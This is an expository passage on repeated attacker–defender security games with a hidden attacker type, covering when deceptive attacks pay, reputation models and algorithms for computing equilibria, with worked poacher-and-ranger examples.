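With even coverage in round two, both types would start at their favourite targets, and the defender would lose 3 in total instead of 2.5. Coverage of 3/4 is how a naive defender would respond, because it would take the first attack as proof of the type. Type A would then start at target 2 to draw the guard away from target 1. Only coverage of 2/3 makes type A willing to start at either target, and the same holds for type B by symmetry. (The defender could also treat the two targets differently, as long as the two coverage figures average 2/3.)

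The defender is willing to use 2/3 because it expects to lose 1.5 in round two whatever it does, given that type A will attack target 1 and type B will attack target 2. It covers the attacked target more heavily to remove the attacker's gain from attacking a favourite target early. The defender's belief about the attacker's type is therefore not enough to determine its strategy.

When type A starts at target 2, it makes a deceptive attack. It gives up 1 in round one and gains 1 in round two, so its total is the same as from a myopic attack. The totals must be equal, because if deceptive attacks did better, both types would always make them, and the defender could infer the type from the attack as easily as if both always attacked myopically. The attacker benefits because the defender is unsure which kind of attack it has seen.

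### The example over more rounds

A simple plan for a longer game is to attack evenly until the last round and then go for the favourite target. It earns 1 + 1/(2T) per round. Solving the game backwards from the last round shows that the attacker can do slightly better:

| Rounds | Reveal the type in round one | Hide it until the last round | Best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
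| 3 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

With three rounds, each type should attack its favourite target in round one with probability 0.7. Up to 0.7, each increase of 0.1 in this probability raises the attacker's payoff by 0.1 in round one and lowers it by 0.05 in later rounds. Above 0.7, each further increase of 0.1 lowers the payoff in later rounds by 0.3.

Suppose the first attack hits target 1, raising the defender's belief in type A to 0.7. In round two, type B attacks target 2 for certain, while type A attacks target 1 with probability 4/7. A second attack on target 1 reveals that the attacker is type A, but an attack on target 2 returns the belief to 1/2. With four rounds, the attacker reveals less at the start, attacking its favourite target with probability 13/22, or about 0.59.

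### Hidden penalties

The advice reverses if the types differ in what they lose when caught. Suppose every attacker gains 1 from a successful attack on either target. Type C loses 4 if caught at target 1 and nothing if caught at target 2, and type D's losses are the reverse. The types might be two poachers with previous convictions in different districts, each facing prison if caught in one district and a warning if caught in the other.

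Let p now be the belief in type C. An attacker that ignores its type has an average penalty of 4p at target 1 and 4(1 − p) at target 2, and the value of the round is

u(p) = (1 − 16p(1 − p))/6.

If the attacker ignores its type, its expected payoff is 1/6 when the defender knows the type and −1/2 when the defender thinks both types are equally likely. The payoff curve is convex, so the straight line joining its endpoints lies above it, at 1/6. In the long run, the attacker should therefore act on its type and let the defender learn it.

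Against a known type C, the defender covers target 2 with probability 5/6 and relies mostly on the penalty to deter attacks on target 1. Type C then earns 1/6 per round. To stay hidden, it would have to attack each target half the time while the defender covers both equally. It would average 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 4 = −1.5 at target 1 and 1/2 at target 2, or −0.5 per round overall, so it does better by revealing its type. In the running example, by contrast, a type A attacker that hides still gains something at its less valuable target and keeps the defender from concentrating on the better one.

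Revealing the type immediately is exactly optimal in games of up to four rounds. Each type attacks the target where it loses nothing if captured, earning 1/2 in the first round and 1/6 in each later round. In games of five or more rounds, this plan is no longer an equilibrium because bluffing would be profitable. If the defender took the first attack as proof of the type, type C could attack target 1 once, earning 2 less than it would from attacking target 2. The defender would then mistake it for type D and cover target 1 with probability 5/6, so type C could attack target 2 and earn 5/6 instead of 1/6 in each remaining round. Over four more rounds it would gain 8/3, which is more than the 2 it gave up. Optimal play in these longer games therefore includes an occasional risky first attack. By the theorem, the benefit per round of any such bluffing approaches zero as the game gets longer.

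The contrast between gains and penalties does not depend on the particular numbers. In any game with two targets and one guard where a caught attacker gets 0, u = xy/(x + y), where x and y are the average gains at the two targets. This is half the harmonic mean of x and y. The harmonic mean is concave, so types that differ only in their gains never benefit in the long run from revealing themselves, however many types there are.

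If instead every type gains the same amount g at both targets and the types differ only in their penalties, then u = g − ab/(a + b), where a and b are the average amounts the attacker loses if captured at each target, including the lost gain. The minus sign makes the function convex, so full revelation is always at least as good in the long run as hiding. Types that differ in both gains and penalties need a separate calculation.

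### When the attacker should reveal part of its type

Hiding the state completely and revealing it completely can both be mistakes. In another of Renault's games, with two equally likely states a and b, the uninformed player chooses left, middle or right. If it chooses left, it loses 4 in state a and nothing in state b. Middle reverses these losses. If it chooses right, the result depends on whether the informed player chose top or bottom. The uninformed player loses 2 if that choice matches the state (top in a, bottom in b) and gains 2 otherwise.

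If the informed player reveals the state, the opponent picks whichever of left and middle loses nothing, and the informed player earns nothing. If it reveals nothing, the opponent takes the bet and, at even odds, loses nothing on average. The informed player does better by picking top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, then repeating that choice in every round. After seeing top, the opponent believes with probability 3/4 that the state is a. It now loses 3 on average with left, 1 with middle, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 with the bet. After seeing bottom, the losses are the same with left and middle exchanged. The opponent's smallest average loss is 1 in both cases, so the informed player earns 1 per round.

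The graph of u in this game has two peaks, at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, and is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1. A string stretched over the graph runs level between the peaks. The informed player does best when the opponent is confident enough about the state to find the bet unattractive, but not confident enough to choose the free option safely.

This is not a security game, but an attacker in a similar position would give the defender one real but unreliable clue about its type, then choose its later attacks without regard to its type. An observer might think the attacker was careless after seeing the first attack, or that it was hiding its type if they saw only the later ones.

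### How quickly the advantage fades

The rate of 1/√T in the theorem is the best possible for games in general. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) studies games in which u is zero at every belief, so the informed player profits only from its information. The total profit over T rounds can grow as fast as √T, as in an example Shmuel Zamir constructed in 1971. In others of these games, the total never exceeds a fixed amount, however long play continues.

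A model of a financial market can show either pattern, depending on which prices are allowed. Two traders repeatedly name prices for an asset worth either 0 or 1, and whoever names the higher price buys a unit from the other. Only one trader, the insider, knows which value is correct. If prices can be any number, the insider can use tiny price changes that each reveal very little about the asset's value, and total profit grows like √T. If prices must be whole cents, every useful change reveals a substantial amount, and the insider's total profit is bounded.

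Sandomirskiy traces the difference to the uninformed player's best response when nobody uses the information. If a finite set of mixed strategies includes a best response to every belief, the total is bounded. If the best response is unique and changes with the belief over some range of beliefs, the total grows like √T. These results do not cover the running example, where u is not zero. In that example, the attacker's total profit above 1 per round is 0.5 for one or two rounds, 0.6 for three and about 0.64 for four.

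The bound on the attacker's extra payoff per round also depends on the number of possible types, d. The older bound was M√(d − 1)/√T. *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games* (Neyman, 2012) replaced √(d − 1) with √(2 ln d). The older bound is slightly better for two types, but for 100 types the new one reduces the factor from about 9.9 to 3.0, so the same guarantee takes about a tenth as many rounds.

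Neyman's proof measures the defender's uncertainty by its entropy. Each change in the defender's belief reduces this entropy on average, and the total expected reduction cannot exceed the initial entropy. Neyman also showed that no bound of this general kind can grow more slowly with the number of types. A ranger facing many possible kinds of poacher therefore needs more time to neutralize the poacher's informational advantage, but not prohibitively more.

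### Payoffs other than averages

The theorem assumes that both sides care about their average payoff. Aumann and Maschler argued that the long-run average suits games whose length the players do not know or find too cumbersome to take into account. But a park might care only whether poaching stays below the rate at which its elephants can recover, and an investor may dislike fluctuations as well as low returns.

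*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extended half of the theorem to infinite games with payoffs of this sort, requiring only that changing what happened in a finite number of rounds leaves the payoff unchanged. The most the informed player can guarantee is still Cav u, where u is now the value of the whole infinite game when neither side knows the state. The informed player needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Delaying would not help, because the opponent could wait for the information, and the rounds spent waiting would not affect the payoff.

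The defender's half of the theorem can fail when the payoff is more general than an average. With an average payoff, the defender can keep a score for each type and correct its play when a score gets too high, but with a more general payoff there may be no score until the game is over. In Castellon Koltun and colleagues' proof, the defender instead tracks its belief about the attacker's type and changes strategy whenever that belief has moved far enough. To do this, it must know the attacker's strategy. They give an example in which the game has no value, because no single strategy of the uninformed player limits the informed player to the payoff that the informed player can guarantee.

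Their result also doesn't cover discounted payoffs, in which earlier rounds count for more. Most poachers probably prefer money this season to money next season. Aumann and Maschler's original strategies remain close to optimal for a patient enough attacker, but an impatient one has more reason to use its secret early.

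## In the general-sum game, when does the attacker mislead the defender?

In the zero-sum game, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains by hiding its type. In the general-sum game, the defender has its own payoffs, so it may lose more than the attacker gains, less, or nothing. The general-sum game also has no single value, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. The benefit of hiding may therefore depend on which equilibrium the players follow.

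Suppose that in the running example there is one round, the two types are equally likely, and type B gains 6 at target 2 instead of 3. The defender still loses 2 from a successful attack at either target. If it covers target 1 with any probability between 1/7 and 3/4, type A attacks target 1 and type B attacks target 2. The defender then loses 1 on average whichever target it guards, so every coverage in that range is an equilibrium. The attacker's average payoff rises from about 1.7 when the coverage is 1/7 to about 2.6 when it is 3/4. A zero-sum defender would choose 1/7, because type B does more damage at target 2, but the general-sum defender has no reason to prefer it.

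### A secret that costs the defender nothing

With the original gains of 3 and 1 and two rounds, both attacker types in the zero-sum game attack each target with equal probability in round one, then attack their favourite targets in round two. The defender covers each target with equal probability in round one, then covers the target just attacked with probability 2/3. The same play is an equilibrium of the general-sum game. The attacker's payoffs and the coverage are unchanged, so neither type has a reason to deviate. The defender faces an even chance of an attack on each target in both rounds, so it loses 1 per round wherever it puts the guard.

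| Two rounds | Attacker's total | Defender's loss, zero-sum | Defender's loss, general-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides know the type | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Only the attacker knows it | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

Hiding its type gains the attacker 1 in both versions, but it doesn't increase the general-sum defender's loss. This defender can cover the two targets evenly and lose 1 per round against any attacker, so deception can't make it lose more than that in equilibrium. It also loses 1 per round against a known type, because a known type attacks evenly. The same result holds when the two targets have unequal losses. If the defender loses x from a successful attack on target 1 and y from one on target 2, it loses xy/(x + y) per round against a known type and can hold its loss to the same amount against a hidden one.

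The defender would therefore gain nothing from learning the attacker's type openly, but would benefit from learning it in secret. If the defender knew it faced type A and the attacker did not realize this, the defender could guard target 1 in round two and lose nothing in that round.

With three rounds, the attack probabilities in the two versions begin to differ. The attacker can still earn 3.6 in total in both, and the defender can use the same coverage. But in the general-sum game each type attacks its favourite target first with probability 3/4, compared with 0.7 in the zero-sum game. After a first attack on target 1, the general-sum defender believes with probability 3/4 that it faces type A. In round two, type A then attacks target 1 with probability 2/3, while type B certainly attacks target 2. The overall chance of an attack on target 1 is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which keeps the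 defender willing to randomize. The zero-sum probabilities differ because the defender in that game also considers how much each type would take.

### When secrecy does cost the defender

The defender has more to lose when it could completely stop an attacker whose type it knew. Suppose type A gets 3 from a successful attack on target 1 and 2 if caught there. At target 2, it gets only 1 if the target is open and 0 if it is guarded. Type B has the same payoffs with the targets swapped. Both types might want publicity from striking a particular landmark and get most of it even if they fail. In a single round, each attacks its favourite target no matter where the guard is.

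A defender that knows the type guards that target every time and loses nothing. If the type is hidden and the odds are even, the defender loses 1 in round one, learns the type from the attack, and loses nothing in round two. If type A attacked target 2 first to draw the guard away, it would get 0.5 on average in round one and 3 in round two, for a total of 3.5. Attacking target 1 both times gives it more, 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. So this defender loses 1 from not knowing the type, even though the attacker never misleads it. In the running example, half of all first attacks are deceptive, yet the defender loses nothing extra. How often an attacker misleads is therefore a poor guide to how much the defender loses from not knowing its type.

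### How Nguyen and colleagues analyse the game

Nguyen and colleagues define each side's total payoff by working backwards. In the last round, it is the expected payoff of that round. In any earlier round, a type's total after a given history of attacks is the sum, over all targets, of

(probability of attacking the target) × (immediate payoff there + total payoff from the next round on, given this attack).

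For type A in the two-round running example, this gives 1/2 × (1.5 + 1) + 1/2 × (0.5 + 2) = 2.5. The defender's total has the same form but also averages over the attacker types, weighted by the defender's current belief.

The main theorem is that the game has an equilibrium in which both players ignore past guard positions. The proof starts with strategies that ignore these positions and defines a rule for improving them. After each history, the rule gives more probability to any action that would do better than the current mix. The rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one pair of strategies unchanged, and at that pair no single change of action helps either player. The proof then works back from the last round to show that neither player can gain by starting to use past guard positions. The defender's belief depends only on the attacks,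 and each player's opponent ignores the guard positions, so those positions contain nothing useful.

In such an equilibrium, the defender's choice of where to guard doesn't affect later rounds. The defender therefore does whatever is best for the current round, given its belief, and only the attacker plans ahead. The defender never sacrifices anything to learn more, because it sees every attack wherever it guards. A ranger who finds snares only in patrolled areas, however, might patrol an area partly to find out who hunts there.

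### Attacks that no type was supposed to make

The other theorem concerns histories that should never arise. Nguyen and colleagues leave these histories out of their definition of equilibrium. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) proposed a stricter standard, sequential equilibrium, which requires every decision to be part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game and players to have beliefs even at points they never expect to reach.

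These beliefs can decide whether a bluff pays. Take the attackers who want publicity, and suppose there are four rounds. If type A attacks target 1 throughout, it gets 2.5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8.5. If it instead starts at target 2, the defender takes it for type B and leaves target 1 open in round two, where type A collects 3. The defender has now seen an attack on each target, which neither type was supposed to produce. Bayes' rule gives no answer, and type A's total depends on what the defender concludes:

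| Defender's belief after the second attack | Type A's total from the bluff |
|---|---|
| Still certain of type B | 0.5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9.5 |
| Even odds | 0.5 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 = 8 |
| Certain of type A | 0.5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.5 |

The attacker benefits from the bluff only if the defender refuses to revise its beliefs. One way to choose among the defender's possible beliefs is to assume that players occasionally make mistakes. Type A would produce this record of play by making a mistake in round one, and type B by making one in round two. If all mistakes are equally rare, the two types are equally likely and the bluff fails.

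Nguyen and colleagues argue that for every equilibrium, as they define it, there is a sequential equilibrium with the same play after every history that occurs. They give each unused action a tiny probability, so that Bayes' rule applies everywhere, and then shrink that probability to zero. This yields a belief after each unreached history. Starting with the shortest of these histories, they replace the players' original strategies there with an equilibrium of the remaining game.

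The theorem is too strong as stated, because its proof puts credible play after unreached histories without checking whether a player would then deviate to reach them. Suppose there are four rounds and both attacker types want publicity from target 1, differing only slightly in how much they value it. The attacker threatens that if it finds target 1 guarded in round one, it will choose between the targets by coin toss in the other three. If the defender leaves target 1 unguarded in round one, it loses 2, then guards target 1 and loses nothing more. If it guards target 1 in round one, it loses nothing in that round but 1 in each later round, for a total of 3. Leaving target 1 unguarded in round one is therefore the best response, and the threat is never tested, so this is an equilibrium by the paper's definition. But the threat is not credible, because the attacker gets at least 2 at target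 1 and at most 1 at target 2, and so would keep attacking target 1 even after finding it guarded. In a sequential equilibrium, the defender therefore guards target 1 from the start and loses nothing.

Sequential equilibria still exist despite this problem, because Kreps and Wilson proved that every finite game has one. This particular threat cannot appear in an equilibrium that depends only on past attacks, because it requires the attacker to react to where the guard stood. But an equilibrium that satisfies the weaker definition needs a separate check that its threats are credible.

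### How often do attackers mislead in random games?

To see how common deception is, Nguyen and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and computed an equilibrium of each. Rewards were between 1 and 10, and penalties between −10 and −1. They say a type 1 attacker lies when it strikes a target that is not the best for the current round, and they recorded the probability of a lie. Each data point averages 220 games. The games have only two or three rounds because larger ones quickly become too slow to solve.

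In two-round games with two types and 4 to 12 targets, lying is rare when the defender is already nearly sure of the type, in either direction, and more common in between. A defender with a firm opinion is hard to mislead. The running example can be solved exactly for comparison. With two rounds, the probability that type A makes a deceptive first attack is:

| Prior probability of type A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
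|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a deceptive attack | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0 |

The curve has a single peak, as in the random games, but it drops to zero well before the defender is certain of the attacker's type. At a prior of 0.8, the defender covers target 1 with probability 3/4 in both rounds, whatever it sees in the first. An attack on target 2 still lowers its belief in type A from 0.8 to 0.6, but that change is too small to alter the defender's coverage, so the attacker gains nothing from it.

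The attacker lied more often as the number of targets grew, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the greater choice of misleading attacks and the larger potential benefit. It lied less often when there were more guards. When there are nearly as many guards as targets, the defender covers everything well whatever it believes, and with a guard at every target the attacker gains nothing by misleading it. With three types and eight targets, the amount of lying depended mainly on the prior probability of the attacker's own type, and less on how the remaining probability was divided between the other two.

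Adding a third round made lying in round one somewhat more common, and lying peaked at higher priors for the attacker's type. When the defender has probably identified the attacker already, it may take two misleading attacks to change the defender's belief, and a three-round game leaves time for both. Attackers who had lied in round one lied again in round two at roughly the overall rate for that round. Those who had been honest sometimes switched to lying if the prior for their type was low, but hardly ever if it was high, since by then they had little chance of misleading the defender.

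In the running example, by contrast, the probability of a deceptive first attack at even odds falls from 1/2 with two rounds to 1/4 with three. With three rounds, the attacker can also hide its type in round two, so it gains less from hiding it in round one. A type A attacker that misled the defender in round one attacks honestly in round two, always choosing target 1, while one that began honestly makes a deceptive attack in round two with probability 1/3. The results for random games are averages over many sets of payoffs, and individual games may not follow them.

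That average also combines cases that the zero-sum theory separates. In the long run, types that differ only in their gains should hide in simple two-target games, while types that differ only in their penalties should reveal themselves. The random types differ in both. An average lying rate of 30% could mean that attackers lie 30% of the time in every game, or that they always lie in three games out of ten and never in the rest.

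Counting lies has other drawbacks as a measure of deception. A lie that barely lowers the attacker's payoff counts the same as one that forfeits most of a round's payoff. The count also leaves out concealment by attackers who do nothing unusual. In the two-round example at even odds, type A attacks target 1 half the time, and these attacks count as honest even though the defender learns nothing from them. If two types share the same best target, they can hide without lying. However, the count correctly excludes cases where an attacker randomizes because two targets are equally good, as a known type A does.

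### Reputation in short games

Economists studied a similar problem in the early 1980s, with a firm in place of the attacker. Reinhard Selten had described a chain store that faces a potential competitor in each of several towns, one after another. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both. The store has no reason to fight in the last town, so backward induction rules out early price wars, even though starting a few to scare off later entrants seems sensible.

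*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the store's motives reverses this conclusion. In the model, an entrant gains b, between 0 and 1, if the store shares the market, and loses 1 − b if it fights. An ordinary, "weak" store loses 1 by fighting, but there is a small chance that the store is "strong" and prefers to fight. With n towns left, the entrant stays out if it believes the probability that the store is strong exceeds bⁿ. If b is 1/2, the thresholds with one, two, three and four towns left are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Entrants who initially put the probability at 1/10 stay out until only three towns are left, and even a probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep them out with ten or more to go.

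Near the end, the weak store bluffs only some of the time. Suppose three towns are left, entrants believe the store is strong with probability 1/10, and a competitor enters. The weak store fights with probability 1/3. Since the strong store always fights, the belief after a fight is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 1/4, which makes the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. Deceptive attacks in the running example work the same way. With a prior of 0.6, an attack on target 2 brings the defender's belief to 1/2, the only belief at which the defender is willing to vary its coverage in the last round.

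This kind of result carries over to short security games because it requires only enough rounds for the size of the initial doubt, not a long horizon. It also doesn't require the players to move in turn. Kreps and Wilson found almost the same equilibrium when the store and the entrant choose simultaneously, and no difference when the store meets a single entrant repeatedly.

Only the weak store wants to pass for the other type, whereas in the running example types A and B each want the defender to mistake them for the other. A store can keep benefiting from its reputation as long as it fights, but type A benefits from a false reputation only by attacking target 1, which damages that reputation. A store that gives in once also proves that it is weak, while an attacker that hits its favourite target may still leave the defender in some doubt about its type.

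A longer game need not bring more deception in the first round, partly because the attacker can postpone hiding to the next round. In the running example with three rounds, it often does postpone. By contrast, in Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), a firm that fails to fight an entrant once loses its reputation for good, so it has more to protect when more markets remain. The firm's cost of starting a price war can take any value in a continuous range, and entrants cannot see its past profits. Any firm willing to fight with a given number of markets left is also willing to fight with more.

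*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who builds trust through accurate information or useful services and may eventually exploit that trust. An attacker that hits a less valuable target early and its favourite at the end follows a similar schedule. But its early attacks still harm the defender. In the general-sum example, a successful early attack on target 2 harms the defender just as much as one on target 1.

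Some reputation results need a long game. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a patient player who announces what it will do and may be either honest or opportunistic. Each time it keeps its word when observers expected it not to, they become more confident that it is honest. This limits the number of periods in which an opportunist is likely to break its word. Such a limit makes word-breaking negligible over thousands of periods, but a limit of five periods, for example, would rule out nothing in a three-round game.

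All these models also depend on which types the analyst allows. Kreps and Wilson suspected that choosing the right small initial doubts could produce almost any outcome in a long enough game, and pointed out that game theory provides no way to decide which doubts to assume. A security analyst faces this problem when listing the possible attackers.

### Why long games can favour honesty

The general-sum version belongs to a class of games with "known own payoffs", in which the uninformed player knows what every outcome is worth to itself but not to its opponent. Theorists have studied these games mostly over an infinite horizon. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) describes a theorem of Shalev and Koren for players who care only about their long-run average payoffs. It states that the players can get any equilibrium payoffs in an equilibrium where the informed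 player reveals everything immediately, which seems to contradict the short examples.

The running example shows how an attacker can safely reveal its type. If both types always hide by attacking the targets equally often, and the defender covers the targets equally often, the attacker earns 1 per round and the defender loses 1. If the attacker instead reveals its favourite target in round one and then attacks it every time, while the defender guards it in three rounds out of five, the attacker earns 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 per round and the defender loses only 2 × 2/5 = 0.8.

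Neither side gains by cheating. As in the bargain with a known type, if the defender cheats, the attacker splits its attacks evenly across the targets from then on. If the attacker strays from the agreed target, the defender switches to Blackwell's method, which holds either type to an average payoff of 1. Pretending to be the other type doesn't help, because type A would earn only 2/5 per round at target 2. The attacker can safely reveal its type because the threat of punishment stops the defender from fully exploiting that information.

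Renault describes a general form of this arrangement, the joint plan, which Aumann, Maschler and Stearns devised. The informed player encodes a message in its first few actions, and the two sides then play an agreed sequence, with punishment for anyone who departs from it. The message can reveal the type fully or in part. An equilibrium of this form always exists, though proving it for more than two types required a new fixed-point theorem. Hart showed that when the uninformed player's payoffs may also depend on the state, describing all the equilibrium payoffs can require a longer process, in which the players alternate between revealing information and holding joint lotteries to choose their next step. For a lottery with even odds, each player tosses a coin, and the outcome depends on whether the coins match, so neither can bias it alone.

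When the game never ends, the players can use a finite number of rounds for coded messages and lotteries without changing their long-run average payoffs. In a three-round game, the first attack is a third of everything the attacker will do, so the attacker must consider both its payoff and what it communicates. The agreement that makes honesty safe also breaks down when both sides know which round is last.

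Even a small preference for earlier payoffs changes the infinite game. Pęski studied games with two types and players who discount the future slightly. Under a technical condition that leaves enough room to vary the payoffs, the equilibria can yield every payoff possible without discounting, and typically others. Without discounting, the uninformed player must do at least as well against each type as it could by playing safe, because it eventually learns the type and can then protect itself. With discounting, it only has to do well enough on average over the types. A ranger might accept heavier losses this month in the hope that the poacher turns out to be a bushmeat hunter with whom a good arrangement is possible. If the poacher turns out to be an ivory poacher, the ranger can play safe afterwards, but the earlier losses still lower the ranger's overall payoff.

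## How are equilibria computed, and how large a game can be solved?

Even if a program ignores past guard positions, as Nguyen and colleagues' theorem allows, the number of histories grows quickly with the number of targets, N, and the number of rounds, T. There is one attack history before round one, N before round two, N² before round three, and so on. The total is (N^T − 1)/(N − 1):

| Targets | 3 rounds | 6 rounds | 10 rounds |
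|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 63 | 1,023 |
| 5 | 31 | 3,906 | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 111 | 111,111 | 1.1 billion |

A game with five targets, three rounds and two attacker types has 31 histories and requires 465 probabilities: five for the defender and five for each attacker type after each history. That is a small problem by modern standards, but Nguyen and colleagues' program took more than 24 minutes on games of this size. Its running time for two-round games stayed modest up to ten targets. Long games are out of reach because they have too many histories. Short games like this one are slow to solve because each side's best strategy depends on the other's, and the conditions that link them contain products of unknowns.

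### An exact program for the general-sum game

The program builds on the simpler problem of finding one side's best response when the other side's strategy is known. In the last round, if the defender's coverage is known, each attacker type chooses the attack probabilities that maximize its expected payoff. This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual finds the smallest number v that is at least as large as the payoff at every target, which is the type's best available payoff.

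A rule called complementary slackness connects the two solutions. For every target,

(probability of attacking it) × (v − payoff there) = 0.

The calculation starts in the last round and works backwards. In that round, an attacker type attacks a target only if no other target would give it a higher payoff. The same rule applies in earlier rounds, except that the payoff at each target also includes the best total the type can get in later rounds.

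The defender's problem is similar. For a given history and target, let W be the probability that the history occurs and the next attack hits that target, multiplied by what a guard saves there. The defender wants its guards where W is largest. For each history, the dual has one variable λ shared by all targets and a separate variable μ for each target, with λ + μ at least equal to W. At the optimum, the defender covers a target only if λ + μ = W for that target. In addition, μ can be above zero only at a target that is certain to be guarded, and λ can be above zero only if every guard is in use.

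The two-round running example satisfies all these conditions. After a first-round attack on target 1, the defender covers that target with probability 2/3, so type A expects a payoff of 1 from attacking it again and 2/3 from attacking target 2. Type A must therefore attack target 1 with certainty. In round one, attacking either target gives type A a total of 2.5 over the two rounds, so it may mix. In the general-sum version, W is 0.5 at both targets after either first attack. A price of 0.5 with no premiums satisfies the conditions, and the defender may divide its coverage in any way.

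To find an equilibrium, the program must solve for both sides at once. Nguyen and colleagues add a variable, δ, require every product in the slackness conditions to be at most δ, and minimize δ. The products cannot be negative, so δ is zero exactly when all the conditions hold. (The paper prints two of the defender's products with the sign reversed, which would leave those conditions unenforced.) An equilibrium always exists, so the minimum must be zero, and the user can tell whether the solver has reached it. If the solver stops at a small positive δ, no attacker type can gain more than N × T × δ by deviating, which is 0.015 for five targets, three rounds and a δ of 0.001.

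This program multiplies attack probabilities by coverage and by one another, so a solution that no small change can improve is not guaranteed to be the best one overall, as it would be in a linear program. A solver can get stuck at a point where δ is above zero and every small change makes the solution worse.

In the program, W is zero at every target after a history that no type would produce, so any coverage passes the defender's test. The solution may therefore have the defender play badly after unexpected attacks. The paper's definition of equilibrium has the same weakness.

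### Linear programs for the zero-sum game

The zero-sum version is much easier to solve because each side can find an optimal strategy without solving for the other's. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) gives one linear program for the informed player and another for the uninformed player.

To avoid multiplying unknowns, the attacker's program solves for the probability that each type produces each whole sequence of attacks from the start of the game. These probabilities must be consistent, so the probability of attacking target 1 first, for example, must equal the probability of attacking target 1 twice plus that of attacking target 1 and then target 2. For each history, the program takes the payoff the attacker can guarantee in the next round wherever the guard stands and weights it by the probability of that history. It maximizes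 the sum of these weighted payoffs. In the two-round example, they are 1 for round one and 0.75 after each possible first attack, for a total of 2.5.

The defender's program chooses the coverage after every history and a ceiling on each type's total payoff. No sequence of attacks may earn a type more than its ceiling, and the program minimizes the average ceiling, weighted by the prior. In the two-round example, coverage of 1/2 and then 2/3 at the target just attacked gives type A these totals:

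| Type A's attacks | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Target 1, then target 1 | 2.5 |
| Target 1, then target 2 | 2.17 |
| Target 2, then target 1 | 2.5 |
| Target 2, then target 2 | 0.83 |

Type A's ceiling is therefore 2.5, and by symmetry so is type B's.

With five targets, three rounds and two types, the attacker's program has 343 unknowns, which ordinary software can handle in a fraction of a second. With two targets and ten rounds, it has 5,117, which is still a small problem. With five targets and ten rounds, it has about 27 million. The program's size grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but only in proportion to the number of guard placements. In the game with two targets and ten rounds, a standard method that recorded guard positions would have to distinguish about a million complete sequences of play instead of 1,024.

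Li and Shamma also treat infinite games with discounting. They cut the game off after a fixed number of rounds, and the resulting error shrinks exponentially as that number grows. Their solutions are optimal from the start of the game. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires best responses after an opponent's mistake, which these solutions don't guarantee.

If the zero-sum game continues forever and both sides care about average payoffs, its length no longer adds to the computation. The value is Cav u at the prior, where Cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, compute it by placing a grid over the possible beliefs and solving, at each grid point, a one-round game in which the attacker ignores its type. A final linear program finds the mix of grid points that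 averages to the prior and gives the highest payoff. The attacker splits the defender's belief among these points at the start, and the defender uses Blackwell's method.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a grid spacing of 0.01 keeps the error within 0.01. The published proof rounds each belief to the nearest grid point, which can shift the average belief away from the prior, but dividing each belief among the surrounding grid points fixes this. At that spacing, the grid needs 101 points for two types, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five, so the method suits games with many targets but few types. In Renault's game where partial revelation is best, a grid spacing of 1/4 includes both peaks of u and gives the exact value of 1, while a spacing of 1/3 misses them and gives 2/3. No version of the method can be exact in every game, because the optimal probabilities are sometimes irrational.

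### Learning a strategy for each belief

Chen and colleagues tried to avoid listing histories. In their method, Temporal-Induced Self-Play (TISP), a player's strategy depends on the round and the defender's current belief about the attacker's type instead of the full record of attacks. With two types, this belief is a single number, however many rounds have passed.

Training starts with the last round. The program chooses a set of sample beliefs and, for each one, trains neural networks for the two sides by having them play each other repeatedly. It then works backwards one round at a time, using the results for the following round to estimate what each outcome is worth, so each step is in effect a one-round game. The sample beliefs cover the whole range, so the networks also train on situations that rarely arise in normal play. For a belief between the sample points, the program averages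 the strategies at those points, giving most weight to the nearest.

One version of TISP adjusts strategies by policy gradient, which makes small changes in whatever direction raises the expected payoff. Changing the attack probabilities alters the payoff directly, and it also alters how strongly each attack indicates a particular attacker type. For instance, if type A attacks target 1 more often, an attack there becomes stronger evidence of type A. Chen and colleagues add a term to the gradient for this effect on beliefs. Another version uses regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in earlier training rounds.

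To test the extra term, Chen and colleagues designed a two-round game in which player 2 may guess player 1's type at the end. Player 2 gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 20 for a wrong one. Player 1 gets 5 if player 2 guesses at all, and 1 for choosing action 1 in the first round. With the extra term, player 1's two types learned to behave differently and earned 5.99 and 5.26. Without it, both types nearly always chose action 1, player 2 declined to guess, and each type earned about 1.

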